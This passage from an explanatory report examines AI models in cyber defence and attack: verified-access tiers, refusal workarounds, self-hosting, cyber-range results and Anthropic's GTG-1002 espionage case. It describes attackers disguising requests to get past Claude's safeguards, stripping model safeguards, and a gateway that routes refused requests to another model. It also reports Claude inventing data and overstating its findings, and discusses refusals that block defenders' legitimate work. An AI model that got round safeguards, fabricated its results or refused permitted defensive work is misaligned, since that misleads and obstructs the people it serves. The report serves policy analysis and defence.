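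| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | authorised penetration testing, exploit development | two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | none set |

Much everyday security work with Claude, such as reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting through alerts, needs no verification. But in October Anthropic warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis for unverified users. Analysts responding to incidents are therefore among the people who most need verified access.

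To qualify for Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections. Higher tiers have stricter requirements. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can seek Red Team Access only if it has existed for a year, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security and can document recent work. Anthropic and the American government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic also considers whether a foreign authority could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military,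 intelligence or police customers.

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier, including Mythos 5.2, and adjusts their safeguards to the tier. OpenAI instead follows a principle of "safeguards that rise with capability", so Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable general model. OpenAI (2026) had rated an earlier Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Only organisations with Red approval get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals cannot apply for Red. A freelance incident responder can therefore use the newest model with its ordinary safeguards or an older one with fewer. Blue also offers little help with offensive requests. In tests described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2% of advanced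 offensive requests, compared with 95% for the specialised model in Red.

Verified users still face some blocks. Anthropic forbids extortion, attacks that knock services offline, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, at every tier. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn approved users that they may still meet refusals during permitted work. Approval may also have no effect at first. At OpenAI, administrators have to enable Daybreak for their staff or projects, and users of its coding app also have to switch it on before making a request. Someone who first learns about these settings during an incident will lose time changing them.

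Anthropic's target of two days for Defense Access is shorter than the seven working days it promised in October. But the average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's data reaches a second machine in 29 minutes, so applying after detecting an attack is too late to help. Verified access helps teams that arranged it in advance, but even they can lose it. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification. In July a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that verification failed even though they had passed the identity check. Support replied that it allowed no retries or appeals, though OpenAI has since allowed second attempts in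 some cases. It is unclear how often applicants fail this way, because this is one complaint and OpenAI gives no figures for rejections.

### Models that defenders control themselves

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, considers this dependence the real problem. When a model refuses to explain a piece of malicious code, the analyst has to do the work by hand while the intruder carries on. Talos calls this a "safety penalty". It wants security teams to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. The model can still have safeguards, but the organisation must choose them, so that a provider's policy change or unannounced update cannot disrupt an investigation.

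Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar argument after his company's investigation. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. Delangue's complaint is about models refusing defenders' requests, which verified access might solve. Following Sacks's argument would also remove the limits for attackers, since they can use the Chinese models too.

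Talos suggests several ways to gain control. An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, but Talos admits that the specialised chips can take months to obtain, the initial cost is high and most security teams lack the expertise. It can also bring its own model to a hosting company that adds no refusals. This avoids the need to own hardware, but dedicated capacity is often scarce. Shared capacity is easier to find, but it may bring back both the refusals and the worries about who sees the data.

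An organisation can also keep a hosted frontier model for most work and add a gateway, a program that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a smaller model under the organisation's control. Talos uses this method to get refused requests answered, whereas Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 uses much the same mechanism to keep its strongest model from answering sensitive ones. Talos warns that the two models may interpret the same request differently, and that a local fallback is a second system to maintain. Another drawback is that the weaker model receives the questions providers are most likely to refuse, those about working exploits and malicious code, which can be among the hardest in an investigation.

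The last proposal, which Talos calls its most speculative, is for companies in one industry to pay jointly for a model, extending the groups they already use to share threat information. Members would have to agree on rules of use, and if the whole industry were attacked, they would all need the same machines at once.

Cisco sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in how its customers build their defences. But not all its interests favour open models, because Axios lists it among the companies that OpenAI allows to build its restricted models into their products. Talos's claim that safety measures don't hinder attackers is true of those who have already left hosted models, but the 2025 espionage group was still using Claude Code and had to disguise its requests. Criminals also need the chips and expertise that Talos says self-hosting requires. A state can afford both,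 and some criminals will steal the computing power, but a novice may find the hardware as much of an obstacle as a hospital would.

Talos accepts that only months earlier, defenders had good reason to tolerate refusals from hosted frontier models, which reasoned and wrote code much better than open-weight ones. It thinks open-weight models have since closed most of that gap. If a defender's own model is nearly as good as the hosted one, using it avoids the delay a refusal would cause. If it is much worse, the defender has to choose between risking a refusal from the hosted model and accepting a poor answer from their own.

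### Small organisations and stolen credentials

Both verified access and self-hosting could leave out the organisations that most need help. A small council may have no security specialist to name in an application and no money for chips. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to organisations on ordinary paid plans and requires no professional certificates, but an applicant must already protect its accounts with a second proof of identity and replace its software access keys every week. From 15 December 2026, it will also need stronger sign-in methods and will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys. An organisation that has neglected basic security, as many of the NCSC's examples have, may not meet these requirements. Location can also rule an applicant out, since OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

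For a small organisation, the most practical option may be to hire a security firm. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a customer's behalf, after a separate review that takes about a week. The firm's staff operate the model and check the results, and the customer receives only the finished work. OpenAI bars users from extending Daybreak to their own customers, but runs a separate partner programme for such services. A council could therefore benefit from a restricted model without being verified itself or buying hardware. It would still have to sign the contract before an incident, and during a large wave of attacks it would compete with the firm's other customers for attention.

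Thieves also want verified accounts, because whoever controls one can get answers that the provider refuses to give strangers. An intruder in a security team's systems might find the keys to its AI tools. The physical keys and weekly replacements are meant to make theft harder, or at least to limit how long a stolen key works. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections and background checks on staff.

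OpenAI concedes that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Its terms make customers responsible for everything done with their credentials, require them to report suspected theft immediately and allow OpenAI to suspend their access at its sole discretion. These terms protect OpenAI as well as the public, but could discourage a small organisation without a lawyer. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI can at least monitor a stolen account and close it.

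### Open-weight models and the risk from China

Attackers can also use the open-weight models that Talos recommends to defenders. Talos accepts this, since keeping the models from defenders would not keep them from anyone else. It is a harder problem for supporters of broad blocks, because a refusal stops an attacker only if no freely available model would do the job. They can argue that hosted models are still more capable, so a block keeps the newest abilities from attackers for a while and gives defenders time to fix flaws.

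That lead may now be short. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation by two Republican committee chairmen. It cites an American developer's assessment that by September the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits on its own, with ability comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April. The chairmen add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source testing tool with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

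If these comparisons hold, withholding a hosted model gave defenders about five months in this case. Whether that helped depends on what they did with the time. Equal scores in building exploits do not prove that the two models are equally good at carrying out a whole intrusion, so the hosted model may have kept an advantage there.

The chairmen also worry about defenders' own use of Chinese models, which they compare to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model can be harder to remove, because companies adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may also behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. Their 12 recommendations include barring such models from federal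 contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The strength of this objection depends on how a security team uses the model. Delangue's company ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, which kept the evidence within the company. But running a model locally does not reveal whether it overlooks certain malicious programs, by accident or design. Analysts can guard against that by checking important findings with a second model or by hand, though this takes more time. An agent that can change live systems deserves much more suspicion than one that only reads logs.

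A ban in critical infrastructure could leave a power company without a fallback when a hosted model refuses to help. The chairmen recognise part of this problem. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), their inquiry examined whether American policy forces organisations to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. They recommend an American open-weight initiative. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would likewise promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An American model would ease worries about who trained it, but attackers could still download it and remove its safeguards, as they can with a Chinese one.

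### What refusals cost each side

The timing condition D + I + C < G helps to show what evidence could settle. Suppose refusals add a delay x to the defender's investigation and a delay y to the intruder's progress towards its goal. The condition for a successful defence becomes:

D + (I + x) + C < G + y

In any one intrusion, refusals help the defender only if they delay the intruder more than the responder. If a responder loses 40 minutes finding another model while the intruder already uses an open-weight model and loses no time, the defender is 40 minutes worse off. If the responder has verified access and the intruder has to spend a day getting around a block, the defender gains nearly the whole day.

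The harm to defenders therefore depends on how many requests models refuse, which requests they refuse, how urgent the work is and how quickly the analyst can get an answer elsewhere. A refusal may delay a team by only seconds if it has a tested fallback, or by an evening if it has never considered what to do when a model refuses.

A refusal's effect on attackers depends on what they do next. They may rephrase the request, switch to an open-weight model, continue by hand or give up. The value of refusals therefore also depends on how many attacks they prevent from starting, which a comparison of response times doesn't measure because it leaves out attackers who give up.

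## How much of an intrusion can models carry out in tests?

A refusal can slow an intruder only if the model would otherwise have done the work. Researchers test how much models can do by running agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack does no harm. Much of the public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release.

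The AI Security Institute (AISI) has followed models' cyber abilities since 2023. In some of its tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while an intruder has to chain dozens of steps across several machines.

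Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long intrusion. An agent that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would complete a 32-step intrusion in about 14% of attempts, assuming that the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, which narrows the gap, but models with similar scores on single exercises can still differ sharply on a whole network.

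### The Last Ones

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database. It groups the steps into nine milestones so an agent gets credit for partial progress.

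In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus carried out half the steps on average without reaching the goal, which in a real company might mean several compromised machines but no stolen database.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and the AI Security Institute expected a higher limit to improve its results. A score on a range therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

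Later results improved quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, where the earlier version had got stuck in the office part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step ranges. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

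An attacker who can try again does not need a high success rate on each attempt. With a 30% chance per attempt, three independent attempts give about a 66% chance of at least one success, and with a 60% chance they give about 94%. But retries carried no risk in The Last Ones, because agents were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm and nobody was there to respond.

AISI also gave the agents access to the network at the start and built an exploitable route through it for them to find. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, vulnerable networks on its own once it had access, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown.

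### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the range contains no deliberately planted route to compromise. A model could get through only by exploiting weaknesses the builders had overlooked.

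*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range with three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate staff, network management and research. The protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and security software on individual machines. The agents started without login credentials and were told to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no instructions on how to do it.

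AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table combines their success rates with the medians from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

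An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The most widely quoted figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took about three times as long and cost $168, more than three times as much, which is still little compared with the wages of a skilled team. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, at roughly $2.30 per million. At that rate, an attempt at The Last Ones that used its whole budget would cost about $230, although prices differ between models, and Mythos Preview may have cost much more or less.

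Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, but the model might still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would complete 12 runs in a row about one time in 20. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is clearer because Sol failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

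AISI was particularly struck that the Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters to the dispute over basic security because closing known weaknesses is more likely to stop an agent that can only reuse known techniques.

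The result also supports OpenAI's own rating of the two models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it meets either of two tests. The first is building working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI's evidence is most directly relevant to the second test.

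AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to last much longer. Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months that people had spent on the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the network, not attacking it. A fair comparison would give skilled human testers the same network, the same objective and no planted route.

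### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real company

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the test's success rate doesn't measure how often someone using the public version would succeed.

The range had automated security software but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond to alarms. The test therefore measured G, the intruder's time to its goal, but none of the defender's times in the condition D + I + C < G. Every successful run took more than five hours, so a team that could have detected, investigated and contained the intrusion within five would have stopped them all. Few organisations can count on responding that quickly, judging by the median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's cases.

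The measured G also can't be applied directly to other networks. An agent might work more slowly if it had to avoid detection, or finish sooner if the network were weaker. An attacker who had worked out a technique on one company could skip much of the research on the next.

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. They had no passwords, but AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models can break in from the internet, but better evidence of what they can do afterwards. This is relevant because real intruders often begin with a foothold they have bought or stolen. Even then, an intruder on one employee's laptop might not be able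 to reach such well-protected systems so directly.

Zorz lists other simplifications. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly inside a simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent patches. The agents only had to gain control of one part of the network, so the test did not show whether they could keep that access or use it to do damage. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. This helped the agents by giving them less to search, but it also removed many of the entry points that attackers normally rely on.

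AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling." Better software around the model, a larger budget or an experienced person steering it might each improve the result. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and most criminals would have reason to supervise the model if that made it more successful.

A separate evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, gives a more cautious picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but it lacked a protection and some patches that a fully hardened network would have, which may partly explain the apparent conflict. Irregular's tests also suggest why the absence of a security team matters. On short individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra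 scored 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, it scored 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

### Two academic tests with much lower scores

Two groups in China have published tests in which agents did far worse than in Zero Energy. Differences in the models, time limits and networks help explain the gap.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open set of ranges built at Fudan University in Shanghai. One part contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which the agent has to find and exploit from outside. The other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and the agent has to take control of as many as possible from an entry point. Only 43 of those machines are on a usable attack route, and the other 113 are there to waste the agent's time, as many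 machines in a real network would.

The tests covered six combinations of a model and a coding agent. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, did best, with an average success rate of 16.1% on the web flaws and 31.7% inside the networks. Hints about where the flaws were and what kind to expect raised those rates to 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the flaws was therefore a large part of the difficulty, though the agent still failed at most tasks even with the hints.

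Agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and often failed to use information from one compromised system to reach the next. Their results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws across three attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt.

Some of these networks include antivirus software, decoy services that raise an alarm when accessed and, in a few cases, a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Agents could adapt when antivirus software removed their programs, and they could make progress inside a network, but they repeatedly triggered the decoys and left warnings in the logs. The overall scores combine networks with and without a simulated defender, so they don't show how many attacks the defender prevented.

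The time limit matters at least as much. Liu, Dai and colleagues stopped each task after two hours, and GPT-5.5 spent an average of 85 minutes on the tasks inside the networks. A two-hour limit would have ended every successful run in Zero Energy before it reached its goal. They also did not test Mythos Preview or either Astra model, so their results reflect an earlier level of ability and a short time limit.

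The Shanghai AI Laboratory's PACEbench is older still. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used models available by the end of January. They divide 32 test environments into four groups: 17 with a single flaw on a single machine, seven with several machines, five that require the agent to move from one machine to another, and three protected by a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The overall score is a weighted average of the success rates in the four groups:

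Score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

Here A to D are the four groups, in that order. An agent gets credit for a task if any of five attempts succeeds, which is more generous than AISI's practice of reporting how many separate attempts succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Claude solved 59% of the single-machine tasks but scored only 13% on those that required moving between machines. No model completed the longest chain.

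According to the paper's text, every model failed all three firewall tests, but the results table credits Claude, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1 with one each. If the text is right, Claude's overall score falls to about 0.27, GPT-5.2's to 0.21 and MiniMax's from 0.153 to 0.09. Claude would still lead, but the scores would no longer support any claim that these models can get past such firewalls.

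| Test | What defended the network | Limit on an attempt | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | no active defence | 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | automated security software, no team | none reported | 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AgentCyberRange, inside networks | antivirus, decoys and simulated defenders in some ranges | 500 steps or two hours | 31.7% of tasks, GPT-5.5 |
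| PACEbench | firewall in three of 32 environments | 80 or 150 steps | score of 0.335, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty, because the models differ and completing 31.7% of many separate tasks is not comparable to finishing one whole intrusion every time. The academic tests add evidence that earlier models got lost among irrelevant machines, performed inconsistently and were noisy, meaning their activity was easy to detect. The Astra models evidently overcame enough of the first two weaknesses to solve Zero Energy, but that was a small network with few distractions and nobody monitoring it for noisy activity.

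### Exploiting flaws and finding them

A model has to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit to get through a network whose weaknesses nobody has pointed out to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, examined these two skills separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), using the public evidence on Mythos Preview.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and even the low end is a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that sceptics who considered the two models about equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or using old tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.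 Newer tests, such as ExploitGym, left room for the difference to show.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and companies that start searching much harder will find more flaws even if the new model is no better than the old one.

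Reports from individual users differ on how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

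That is only one unusually well-checked program, so it can't settle the question, but it suggests that earlier models had already found most of what Mythos Preview could have found there. Epoch AI thinks the new model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it judges their severity better and raises fewer false alarms, which saves people time. Attackers benefit too, since an agent that follows fewer false leads reaches its goal sooner.

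The ability to exploit flaws is more worrying for the speed of an intrusion than the ability to find them. A company may live for years with a flaw that is difficult to exploit, but the flaw becomes urgent once an agent makes exploitation easy. Zero Energy adds evidence that the June review could not, because its agents had to find a route as well as use it. But it tested only one company's models on one network, and we can't tell from its results whether the models got better at finding weaknesses, at exploiting them or at persisting for 15 hours.

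### How far open-weight models trail

AISI has published no results for open-weight models on Zero Energy, so the best direct comparisons come from the academic tests. AgentCyberRange tested three open-weight models under the same limits as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures are averages over three attempts without hints.

| Model | Access | Web flaws | Inside networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | hosted | 16.1% | 31.7% |
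| Claude Opus 4.7 | hosted | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 | open-weight | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Inside the networks, the best open-weight model's success rate was a little under two-fifths of GPT-5.5's. It was much closer to Claude Opus 4.7's, so the gap is mostly between GPT-5.5 and the other models. The comparison is less exact because Claude refused to continue in 12 trials, which Liu, Dai and colleagues left out of its score. DeepSeek and GLM also ran in Claude Code, which was made for another company's models, and might have done better in software designed for them.

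PACEbench found a similar gap earlier in the year. GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model tested, scored 0.166, about half Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. It narrowly beat the hosted Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.161. In both tests, open-weight models trailed the leader by a wide margin and some other hosted models by little or nothing.

A single test can't show how many months open-weight models are behind hosted ones. Measuring that would require testing several generations of models on the same range to see when an open-weight model reaches a score that a hosted one had reached earlier. If the Zhipu model that an American developer compared with Mythos Preview in building exploits also matched it in whole intrusions, it could probably complete The Last Ones. It would be less likely to complete Zero Energy, where even GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

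The gap may also be smaller for finding flaws than for carrying out an attack. According to Epoch AI, the security company AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is a short task, and an attacker can spread such tasks over many cheap models. Taking over a network requires one agent, or a well-coordinated group, to follow a plan for hours, and the open-weight models did worst relative to GPT-5.5 on this kind of work.

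### Tests that would settle more

AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This would remove the ambiguity that the configuration mistake created. If the Astra models succeed from the foothold but fail from outside, keeping intruders out will still give defenders time. If they succeed from both, defenders will depend much more on catching intruders inside the network.

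Tests on a range with an active security team would be more relevant to the speed of defence. Suppose an agent has to take 10 risky actions to reach its goal, and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one. It would get through all 10 unnoticed only about 35% of the time. If the defenders acted on the first alarm they noticed, an agent that always succeeds on an unwatched network could therefore fail most of the time on a watched one. This is a real possibility for GPT-6 Astra, given the nearly identical evasion scores in the Irregular tests.

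Besides whether the agent won, such a test should report when it set off its first alarm, when the defenders understood what the alarm meant, when they contained the agent, and how far it had got by then. With those times, anyone could compare D + I + C with G in a single intrusion instead of combining figures from unrelated cases. Running the range with human defenders, with AI defenders and with both would also show which part of the response AI speeds up.

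Some smaller changes would also help. Testing the Astra models on a larger network, with cloud services and realistic clutter, would show whether they still get lost among irrelevant machines, as earlier agents did. Having a human expert steer the model would better reflect how a capable criminal group might use it. AISI also expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If it tested each new open-weight model with the same budget, the date of the first success among them would show how long defenders had to prepare before anyone could download a model with this ability.

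## How much of real attacks do models already carry out?

Testers can record every step an agent takes on a cyber range, but nobody has such a record of real attacks. The evidence comes from victims who disclose an intrusion, agencies that issue warnings, and developers who catch people misusing their models. Anthropic published the first detailed case in November 2025, and security researchers quickly disagreed about how much of it to believe.

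### The GTG-1002 campaign

That case was the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

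Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It based this on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not define a unit of work. In one of its two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. People accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, so the estimate looks reasonable for the intrusions themselves.

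However, it leaves out the preparation. People had to build the software around Claude, and in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls that software the hardest part of the system.

People also chose the targets. They decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to take and keep. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about 10, but stressed that it was not fully automatic. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. The agent could have worked through the night, but on many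 nights it apparently waited for someone to return to work.

Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed to have found. Each false lead lengthened G, the time the intruder needs to reach its goal. Anthropic considered the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

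The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it a day later. The requests stood out in Anthropic's own records, but the company did not report whether any victim noticed the intruder before Anthropic did.

### What outsiders could check

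Incident reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

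Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements. This helps those partners, but smaller organisations without such agreements still have no indicators to search for.

Even public indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, because they reveal an intruder's presence but not who or what chose each step. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for the information that would settle this: how the agents worked together, where the model made things up, how often people intervened and how reliable the results were. She also asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done just as well. Anthropic had answered some of these questions in general terms, but gave no figures that others could verify.

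Other critics doubted the claim itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they want "90% of the time" when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). But Anthropic's figure was the share of the work Claude did, not its success rate, and the company had reported Claude's false claims and the small number of successes. Later results on cyber ranges make sustained autonomous work more plausible, although they come from newer models.

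According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that he was being manipulated by people who want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and it sells models for defence. That is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong.

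Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. This is speculation, and they may have found Claude Code better for the job. But a more careful group might use a private model and leave no trace with any American developer.

Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos thought the attackers had used existing software, with an agent in place of the usual human operator. On this view, defenders faced no new kind of attack but had much less time to respond. Later evidence has largely supported this more modest interpretation.

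### How typical GTG-1002 was

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), later published by Anthropic, classifies the activity of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malicious software, in preparation for attacks. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one system to others inside a victim's network.

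Between the first and second halves of the year, use of Claude for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for automatically removing data by 6.2%, while its use for developing capabilities fell by 12%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher grew from 33% to 56%.

The risk score combines the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The ratings need some care because Anthropic designed the score and Claude graded the users' technical skill. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 6.5% is not the share of all attackers who use models for lateral movement.

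GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to its software, which let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions, an ability that a count of techniques doesn't measure.

### The cases Anthropic disrupted in 2026

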